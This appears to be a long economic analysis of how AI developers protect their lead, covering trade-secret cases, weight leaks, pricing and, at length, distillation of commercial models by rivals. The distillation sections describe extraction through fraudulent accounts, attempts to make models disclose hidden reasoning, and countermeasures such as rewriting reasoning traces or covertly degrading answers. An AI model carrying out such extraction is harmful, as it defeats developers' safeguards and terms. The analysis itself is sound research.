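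xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried to use this law against an employer that had hired its staff. It sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that departing employees had taken confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the suit in February 2026 and the revised version in June. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) gives her reasons. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former senior engineer, Xuechen Li, to reveal secrets about the Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She dismissed the case "with prejudice", which bars xAI from bringing the same claim again, and said it would be futile for the company to continue.

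Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the case was dismissed because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. The ruling did not settle whether any engineer took anything. Knowing receipt or use is hard for a former employer to establish because the competitor holds most of the evidence. A company may therefore have a good claim against an engineer who copies files but a weak one against the rival that benefits.

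### Theft and leaks

Linwei Ding, then a Google software engineer, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to evidence from his criminal trial reported in VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and then founded his own AI company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

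Ding mainly took information about how to build and run the machines. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) says it covered the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models. Some of the material concerned chip designs meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. In Teece's terms, this was knowledge about a complementary asset, and a competitor would still have had to pay for the chips and the data centre.

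When the trial opened, Ding's lawyers argued that the files did not meet the legal definition of trade secrets, and that Google and the prosecutors were turning workplace rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

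To convict Ding of espionage, prosecutors had to prove more than theft. According to the US Department of Justice's account after the verdict, they argued that he had intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit that government. He upheld the trade-secret convictions, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. Ding was appealing by October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, as well as on the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates.

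According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The engineer still copied material from Google, one of the world's most technically capable companies, for about a year, and police arrested him in March 2024, nearly two years after he began. Punishment may deter other engineers, but it does not make the information secret again.

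Model weights have also leaked. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within weeks someone posted the weights online. MIT Sloan credits that leak with starting a wave of work on open models, because researchers who could not afford to train such a model could now experiment with one. Meta then chose to be more open than its competitors. Two months after the Llama leak, an internal Google memo also leaked. "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI" argued that open-source developers would overtake the big companies as the cost of adapting open models fell.

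Unlike leaked weights, a leaked training method doesn't provide a model, but anyone who learns it can use it in every model they train afterwards, if they have the computing power.

### Do methods now matter more than computing power?

The value of a stolen method depends on what else a rival needs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes curves of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training (lower is better). A competitor can use the curves to see how far behind it is, but they do not explain how to catch up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his company's figures two weeks earlier. Kaplan noted that laboratories rarely share such data.

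Kaplan concludes, according to 机器之心, that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Meta planned to own 350,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2024. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could complete 10²⁶ operations in roughly eight days. If that is enough for a leading model, several companies already have the machines to train one and lack only the knowledge of how to do it.

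Some models may have needed much more. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum discussion of the figures, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that a claim about "most" models could be true even if the largest ones, such as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶.

Other numbers in the same report support the emphasis on methods. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The main difference was that o1 had large-scale reinforcement learning after pretraining and GPT-4.5 did not. The comparison does not completely separate the effect of the method from that of computing power, since reinforcement learning uses computing power too.

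OpenAI's o1 gives an idea of how long a secret about training methods lasts. OpenAI released the first version in September 2024 and hid the model's detailed reasoning from users. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with similar scores, along with its weights and a paper explaining the reinforcement learning. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have caught up that quickly through independent discovery alone.

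Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use it for experiments and for generating training data as well as for the final run. Good methods come largely from those experiments, so someone who steals a method gets the result without paying for the experiments, including those that failed. Secrecy about methods is therefore worth more when, as Kaplan describes, the experiments are expensive and the final training run is comparatively cheap.

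The usefulness of a stolen technique depends partly on the thief's computing resources. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Leaking such a technique would greatly help another large developer but be nearly useless to a small laboratory, so a developer's closest competitors have the most to gain from its secrets.

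### A tight regime that rivals can still get around

Azoulay and colleagues tentatively call the regime tight, meaning that AI technology is hard to copy, but they doubt that this will keep newcomers out for long, because newcomers can compete without copying. Drug companies, they point out, protect their discoveries with patents and secrecy, yet competitors still bring out different drugs of the same class. Google's search engine and Amazon's shopping site relied on technology that competitors understood well, and the two companies kept their customers through better execution and scale. Azoulay and colleagues expect complementary assets to protect AI companies in the same way.

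Recent results fit the second claim better than the first. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November 2026. Anthropic's own models had scored 174.6 in August and 177.4 in September, which would put OpenAI two or three months behind. Even this may overstate the gap, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. The two companies hide their methods from each other, yet their models score nearly the same. It isn't possible to tell from the scores how much of this is due to leaks and how much to clever people working on the same problem.

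Teece advised firms in a tight regime, where innovations are hard to copy, to use the extra time to build the specialised assets. A few months is too short to build a data centre. "Tight" may fit the weights, but it seems too strong for training methods, where secrecy mainly delays well-funded rivals. The delay can still be very valuable to a developer that has a better method ready by the time the old one gets out.

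## Paid access: selling the use of a model without handing it over

Secrecy usually gives a leading AI developer a few months before well-funded rivals offer something as good. Paid access is the main way to earn money in that time.

Most developers charge by the token, a fragment of text about three or four characters long. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that in autumn 2026 the company charged $2 per million tokens of input to its Sonnet 5.5 model and $10 per million tokens of output. The more capable Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20, and Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50. Usage charges brought in 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions the rest.

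### What hosting lets a developer do

| Power | Use for revenue | Use for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for each use | Earns more from customers who use the model more | Little |
| Keep the weights | Stops rivals copying the model | Stops users stripping out its safeguards |
| Watch traffic | Supports billing and shows what customers need | Reveals attempts at misuse |
| Change or withdraw the model | Lets the developer sell upgrades and retire costly versions | Repairs a fault for every user at once |
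| Enforce terms | Keeps out resellers and competitors | Removes dangerous users |

A developer that keeps the weights can also sell one model on different terms to different people. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and the company offers Mythos only through programmes for trusted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Developers enforce their terms on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, compared with 1.45 million in the edition for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. These totals don't measure how much harm the bans prevented, because Anthropic also bans people who break its commercial terms or use the service from a country it doesn't support.

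A developer that hosts its model can police how customers use it, but it has to be willing to lose the revenue from those it bans. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules supplied an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company expanded its monitoring in August and September and warned investors that enforcement could slow its growth. It also acknowledged that some users get around the safeguards or return under new accounts.

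Monitoring can also put off honest customers if the developer keeps records of what they send. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions Fable's "data retention issues" among the likely reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the summer of 2026.

### What a lead is worth

Winter's lead-time formula counts profit only until rivals catch up. An AI developer usually keeps some profitable customers after that point, so the calculation needs a second stage. Over *T* months:

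profit = *M* × *L* + *m* × (*T* − *L*) − *F*

*L* is the lead time in months. *M* is the monthly gross profit (revenue minus the cost of running the model) while the developer is ahead, and *m* is the monthly gross profit after a rival catches up. *F* is the cost of developing the model.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $2 billion and is sold for 12 months. It earns $400 million a month for the first six months, then $100 million a month after a rival catches up. It brings in $2.4 billion in the first half and $600 million in the second, for a profit of $1 billion. The table compares this case with one in which the developer keeps more of its business after the rival catches up.

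| Lead time | Profit if *m* is $100 million | Profit if *m* is $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$800 million | $400 million |
| About 2.7 months | Break-even | About $930 million |
| 4 months | $400 million | $1.2 billion |
| 6 months | $1 billion | $1.6 billion |

Secrecy lengthens the lead, *L*, but a rival can shorten it by training on the model's answers. Complementary assets, such as a sales force or cheap computing, raise *m*. In this example, doubling *m* makes the model profitable even with no lead and cuts the value of each extra month of lead from $300 million to $200 million. A company with strong complementary assets therefore has less to lose by giving its weights away.

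In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI took in $6.1 billion during GPT-5's four months as its flagship model in 2025 and spent $3.2 billion running its models. The gross profit of $2.9 billion, about $700 million a month, did not cover what OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. The estimate includes revenue from all of OpenAI's models, so if anything it overstates GPT-5's profit. But some of that research will also improve later models, and a model that loses money can still attract customers and investors, neither of which this comparison counts.

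Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used an example with round numbers, quoted in Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, to explain how a company can lose money while each of its models makes a profit. A model costs $100 million to train in one year and earns $200 million the next. In that second year the company also spends $1 billion on a successor, so it loses $800 million that year. If the successor then earns $2 billion while the company spends $10 billion on a third model, the loss grows to $8 billion. Both of the first two models earn twice their cost, but the plan works only if sales keep growing as fast as training costs. If one model sells badly, the company could be unable to pay for the next.

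### The six complementary assets

In 2024, Azoulay and colleagues expected six assets to protect the largest AI companies: computing, the capacity to serve customers, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and data from users. Evidence from the next two years supports this expectation much better for some assets than for others.

The evidence is strongest for computing. By November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, with about half due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Few newcomers could sign such contracts. Even an established company suffers when it runs short of computing. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $17 billion, but an operating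 profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blamed expensive computing bought on short-term contracts, which cost $5 billion, along with a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

Anthropic depends heavily on outside suppliers for this capacity, however, so they take part of the gain. It has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), although Google sells a competing model. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2025, when close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, according to press reports cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). Teece's framework predicts this result when an innovator needs specialised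 assets that belong to someone else. All the leading developers can rent computing power, so access to it protects them more from small newcomers than from one another.

Serving a model takes engineers, spare capacity and a way to reach customers. The engineering skill is no longer rare, since independent companies such as Fireworks and DeepInfra run open-weight models for a fee. When many hosts offer the same model, competition should push its price towards the cost of running it, as MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* explains. Reaching customers is harder for a newcomer. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, and Google can build its Gemini models into its search engine, office software and phones.

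However, distributors can weaken a developer's relationship with its customers. In 2026, Google launched an office agent that chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that whoever makes that choice for a business owns the relationship with that business.

Azoulay and colleagues thought proven safety systems would give large developers credibility with the public and regulators, and that strict safety rules would extend their lead. Azoulay told MIT Sloan that anyone who needed such expertise would have to go to "the big players". The revenue at risk from enforcement shows that safety work has a commercial cost, but no comparable figure exists for the sales it wins. It is hard to tell whether a business chose a supplier for its safety record or for its better model. Vetting customers can earn money more directly if it lets a developer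 sell a model it would otherwise withhold.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, have protected developers very little, because rivals can run the same tests on their own models. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark called MMLU to show that many models had matched or passed OpenAI's GPT-4 by autumn 2024. Later, nearly all new models scored too well for the test to separate them. A public benchmark may even help a newcomer prove that it has caught up. Private tests may be more valuable to the developers that design them, but outsiders rarely see them.

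Private training data is cheap compared with computing. A $50 million licence is a small expense for a company like Anthropic, which had $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year at the end of September 2026. Data could become a stronger barrier if courts decide that developers need permission to train on copyrighted text, because only rich companies could then assemble a large collection. Some application companies can also build their own alternatives from open-weight models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

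Azoulay and colleagues were unsure whether user data would give large developers a lasting advantage. A search engine improves as it records which results people choose, which makes the leader hard to displace. Asoni and colleagues found little sign of this cycle in generative AI, partly because conversations are harder to learn from. Three of the four authors have advised technology companies on competition matters, but OpenAI's history supports their finding, since competitors matched its models even though ChatGPT had gained a huge audience first.

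A larger audience doesn't guarantee more revenue either. Anthropic's revenue in October 2026, multiplied by twelve, was about $81 billion, while Patience put the equivalent figure for OpenAI at around $50 billion. The real difference is smaller because, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains, Anthropic counts everything a customer pays through a cloud partner, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

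### Are models becoming interchangeable?

If customers come to see the leading models as interchangeable, they will buy whichever is cheapest, and *m* will fall towards zero. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of tokens had fallen about 600-fold since 2020. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied purchases through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. They found that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, and that the leading models changed frequently.

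Patience argues that open-weight models can limit what everyone else charges without winning much of the market. Anthropic's accounts show some pressure of this kind. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Extra business may not make up for lower prices. Demirer and colleagues estimated that, in the short run, a 10 per cent price cut raises use by only slightly more than 10 per cent, so revenue barely changes but the developer has to pay for the extra computing.

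Yet prices fall fastest for a fixed level of ability, and customers move on to more capable models. Du found that the price of economy models halved about every 1.1 years, while the price of flagship models showed no clear downward trend. Anthropic's prices show the same split. Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million tokens read, according to *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the LessWrong forum. The later Opus 5.5 cost $4, but customers who wanted Fable 5.1 paid $10.

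When prices fall, many customers buy a better model. asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes the journal version of the OpenRouter research, which reports that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, uses an economic model to give one reason why expensive AI models can survive. In that model, people with low-value tasks switch to cheap open models, but those with high-value tasks stay with the premium ones, so a closed developer does best to cut its mid-range prices.

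Spending on OpenRouter fits that prediction. In one week in April 2026, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), closed models accounted for 51.6 per cent of tokens but 84.7 per cent of spending. Customers therefore paid, on average, about five times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. Open models were gaining share, however. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi points out that their share of tokens had stayed below 30 per cent in the earlier study by Demirer and colleagues.

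Most customers also use one model at a time. In the latest month of the OpenRouter data, only 35.8 per cent of applications used two or more models. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, but it makes changing models unusually easy, so technical obstacles can't explain much of this concentration. Business leaders surveyed by Asoni and colleagues said their companies used several suppliers. Both findings could be true if companies keep accounts with several developers but give most of their work to one.

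Customers don't become loyal to a model just by using it. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), another study of OpenRouter, found that customers adopt improved models quickly and that demand for a new model settles within a few weeks. A developer may therefore have little time to respond when a rival releases a better model.

Gross margins are a more direct test, because they would be close to zero if prices had fallen to the cost of serving. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 imply a margin of 48 per cent. The LessWrong post, in its discussion of Opus 4.7, cites an estimate of more than 70 per cent from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40 to 33 per cent in 2025. These estimates cover different products and may count costs differently, but all are far above zero. They exclude most spending on research, which is why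 OpenAI could still make an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025.

Some of the lowest prices may not last. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that they are below the cost of running the models and that lenders are covering the difference. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that such subsidies will end once AI companies sell shares to the public and investors demand profits.

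The summer of 2026 was a partial test of *m* for Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks its models had got worse in practice relative to competitors', yet its quarterly revenue still grew by 47 per cent, after growing by 144 per cent the quarter before. At the end of September, the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. But spending on AI was growing so fast that we can't tell from these figures how many customers would stay with a weaker model in a flat market.

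Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, although the company offers discounts to those who commit to several years. Spellbook, a legal software company, for example, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future services, less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic had committed to spend, mostly on computing.

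## Distillation: how rivals learn from a model they can only query

Under paid access, a competitor can't copy a model's weights, but it can still distil the model by training its own model on the answers it buys. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the competitor's model the student.

Distillation partly revives Arrow's paradox, because a buyer who collects millions of answers can recover useful parts of what the model learned. A token costs the same whether the customer reads it or trains on it, so the developer can't easily charge that buyer more.

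### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software.

1. The developer writes or collects many prompts that exercise the skill.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher displays.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example by running each repaired program to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved text, one token at a time.
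5. It usually trains the student further by reinforcement learning.

The fourth step minimises a quantity called the loss:

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the student assigned to the first token of the teacher's answer, *p*₂ the probability it assigned to the second token given the first, and so on. A token that the student assigned a probability of 10 per cent adds 2.3 to the loss, and one it assigned 80 per cent adds only 0.2. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total loss, which makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's answer.

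In an older form of distillation, described by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean in 2015, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent and Sydney 6 per cent, and the student would learn both figures. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on the open Olmo models, explains in his Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that developers don't expose these probabilities. A paying customer sees only "Canberra", so rivals have to work from the text.

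### What the student learns

*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much a small model gains from the reasoning of commercial ones. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K (% correct) | MATH (% correct) |
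|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| Reasoning from Gemini | 51.8 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning from Claude | 53.6 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning from GPT | 54.8 | 14.8 |

The reasoning greatly improved scores on the easy problems but only slightly on the hard ones. Part of the gain on the easy problems may come from learning to set out a solution, since the untrained student scored below 1 per cent on school arithmetic, which suggests that it wasn't answering in the expected form.

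A student model that is already competent may gain nothing from distillation. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a Qwen model with seven billion parameters scored 68.4 per cent on a set of mathematics problems before distillation and 67.8 per cent after training on a larger Qwen model's full reasoning. When it was trained on the larger model's answers alone, it scored 31.4 per cent. The two models were closely related, so we can't infer from this experiment what a leading Chinese model could learn from Claude.

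A student model easily picks up its teacher's style. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, sometimes identifies itself as Claude, and one user put the rate at about one time in ten, according to Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* attributes such slips to training on a teacher's text, because a student that learns to predict the text also learns its recurring phrases. The slips suggest that K3 trained on Claude's writing, but they don't show how much more capable it became as a result.

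A student may even pick up some of the teacher's private training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a teacher repeats examples from its own training, anyone who trains on its answers receives them too. The developer is then giving away data it paid for along with the answers it sells.

Distillation does not give a competitor the teacher's weights, its computing power or skills that the collected answers don't show. Broad knowledge from pretraining is also hard to copy this way. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimated that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind that of the leading American models. Mowshowitz thinks its later training was less far behind, partly because of distillation.

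Reinforcement learning limits distillation further, because the student model has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert notes that generating those attempts takes most of the computing in this stage of training, and that another model's answers can't replace them. A teacher model can still grade the attempts or invent tasks, and the analyst Ben Thompson has argued that this makes distillation more important. Lambert disagrees, because he thinks the strongest models are too expensive to use as graders on that scale and give messy grades.

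### Who has accused whom

Some of the evidence comes from Chinese developers' own publications. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, drew on more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train a large Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers later described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages.

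Claims of secret collection on a much larger scale come mainly from American companies and the US government. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main skills sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
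| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies got around this through services that resell access. It linked the accounts to the three developers using technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The report is detailed, however, and alleges, for example, that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

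The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their effect. Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was too small to matter for its next model. For the other two companies, he estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, since the Olmo 3 team used a comparable dataset of only 20 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the price of Sonnet 5.5's output in autumn 2026, it would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, though a distiller still has to pay to train its own model.

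The dispute became diplomatic after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. The Next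 Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies described the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Commerce Ministry said the American accusations over K3 had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies distilled Chinese models. At least one American company, Thinking Machines, has said it did. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how the company used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, and says it had a legal way to do so because K2.5 is an open model. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's AI development, and none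 of the six companies answered requests for comment.

### How much distillation explains

Anthropic said in February that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In a July statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei argued that distillation uses computing more efficiently than training from scratch, and could bring Chinese developers within a few months of the leading American models but not level with them. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

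Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, wrote that K3's performance could not be "explained away by distillation". His view carries some weight because OpenAI accuses Chinese companies of distillation. Lambert thought in *Kimi K3* that distillation had made a relatively small contribution at most. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot said changes to its architecture, data and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Those changes could explain much of the improvement, although the efficiency figure is Moonshot's own.

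The dates also cast doubt on the claim that Fable in particular made K3 strong. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, less than seven weeks before K3 appeared, and Lambert thinks distilling from it probably had no effect on K3. But if MiniMax could redirect its collection within a day, Moonshot could perhaps have added some of Fable's answers late in training. Mowshowitz thinks Fable was probably the main source of distilled material, but he too thinks distillation explains only part of K3's ability. He notes that K3's unofficial score on Epoch AI's capability index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

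Gavin Leech, quoted by Mowshowitz, guessed that distillation from Claude accounted for 15 per cent of K3's unusual benchmark gains. He assigned 3 percentage points to imitating Claude's answers, 5 to Moonshot's own data graded by leading models, and 7 to using such models to choose the best of several attempts. He attributed larger shares to tuning for benchmarks and to cheating on them.

The controlled experiments use models far smaller than K3. To measure the effect at the frontier, a developer would have to train the same large model with and without the teacher's answers, and only companies like Moonshot could do that.

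*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher's essay, argues that answers from leading models are very useful for starting to train a student model to reason, but that Chinese developers would not slow down much without them. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies most, because the large technology groups have their own data. These predictions fit Lambert's account that distillation helps developers most when they enter a field that is new to them, and that much work remains afterwards.

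The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that in November 2026, stronger blocks on distillation by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new American limits on overseas data centres, were delaying models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Because the two measures arrived together, we can't tell from the delays how much each one mattered. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 months or more if it lost all access to overseas computing.

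The public evidence therefore supports the view that distillation has helped narrow the gap to a limited extent. It doesn't support the US official's claim that distillation is the main reason.

### How developers protect their answers

Developers can protect a model most directly by hiding its reasoning, which the experiments suggest is the most valuable part of an answer for training. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start. Google soon stopped showing Gemini's, and Lambert thinks the reason was probably fear of distillation. Anthropic and the September advisory both describe attempts to make models write out their hidden reasoning.

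A summary of a model's reasoning gives customers something to check, but competitors can also use it to train their own models. *The Distillation Game* found that training on summaries improved the student model noticeably, though less than training on full reasoning. Hiding reasoning also has a commercial cost. Mowshowitz credits part of DeepSeek R1's popularity to its visible reasoning, which put pressure on other companies to show theirs. DeepSeek had less to protect because it was behind the leading developers. Hiding reasoning also makes a model harder for outside researchers to study.

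A developer can instead alter the reasoning it shows. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested a system that reasons normally and then rewrites its reasoning into poor training material. Student models trained on the rewritten text got worse, including some that were already capable. Simply telling the teacher model to write unhelpful reasoning left the students' accuracy within 3 per cent of the level they reached with ordinary reasoning.

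In September, the American agencies similarly advised developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect malicious distillation, without telling the suspected user. The Next Web warns that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake would receive worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Anthropic has also built systems that look for large numbers of similar requests aimed at one skill, and it shares warning signs with other developers and cloud companies. It tightened identity checks for education, security research and start-up accounts, the account types it said the distillers had exploited most often. These measures can raise a rival's costs, but a persistent rival may return under other names.

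A developer could offer its best models only through its own apps, or only to selected customers. Lambert doubts that any leading company would close its programming interface, because so many customers build products on it. In the lead-time formula, closing the interface might lengthen the lead, *L*, but would reduce the monthly profit, *M*, that makes the lead valuable.

### The law and the policy dispute

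Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The usual legal obstacle is the model provider's terms of use. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict this unless the company gives permission. Lambert wrote in February that no company had acted on such terms against the smaller developers that he knew of.

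Intellectual property law gives Anthropic a weaker claim than its word "illicitly" might suggest. American trade-secret law generally lets a company study a product it has obtained lawfully, and copyright protects human authorship, so a model's answers may have no copyright owner. Fake accounts strengthen the developer's case, because misrepresentation can be an improper way to obtain a secret. A judgment against a company in China would also be hard to enforce. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when it published its accusations. The article also reports the charge that Anthropic was being hypocritical. In September 2025, the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models.

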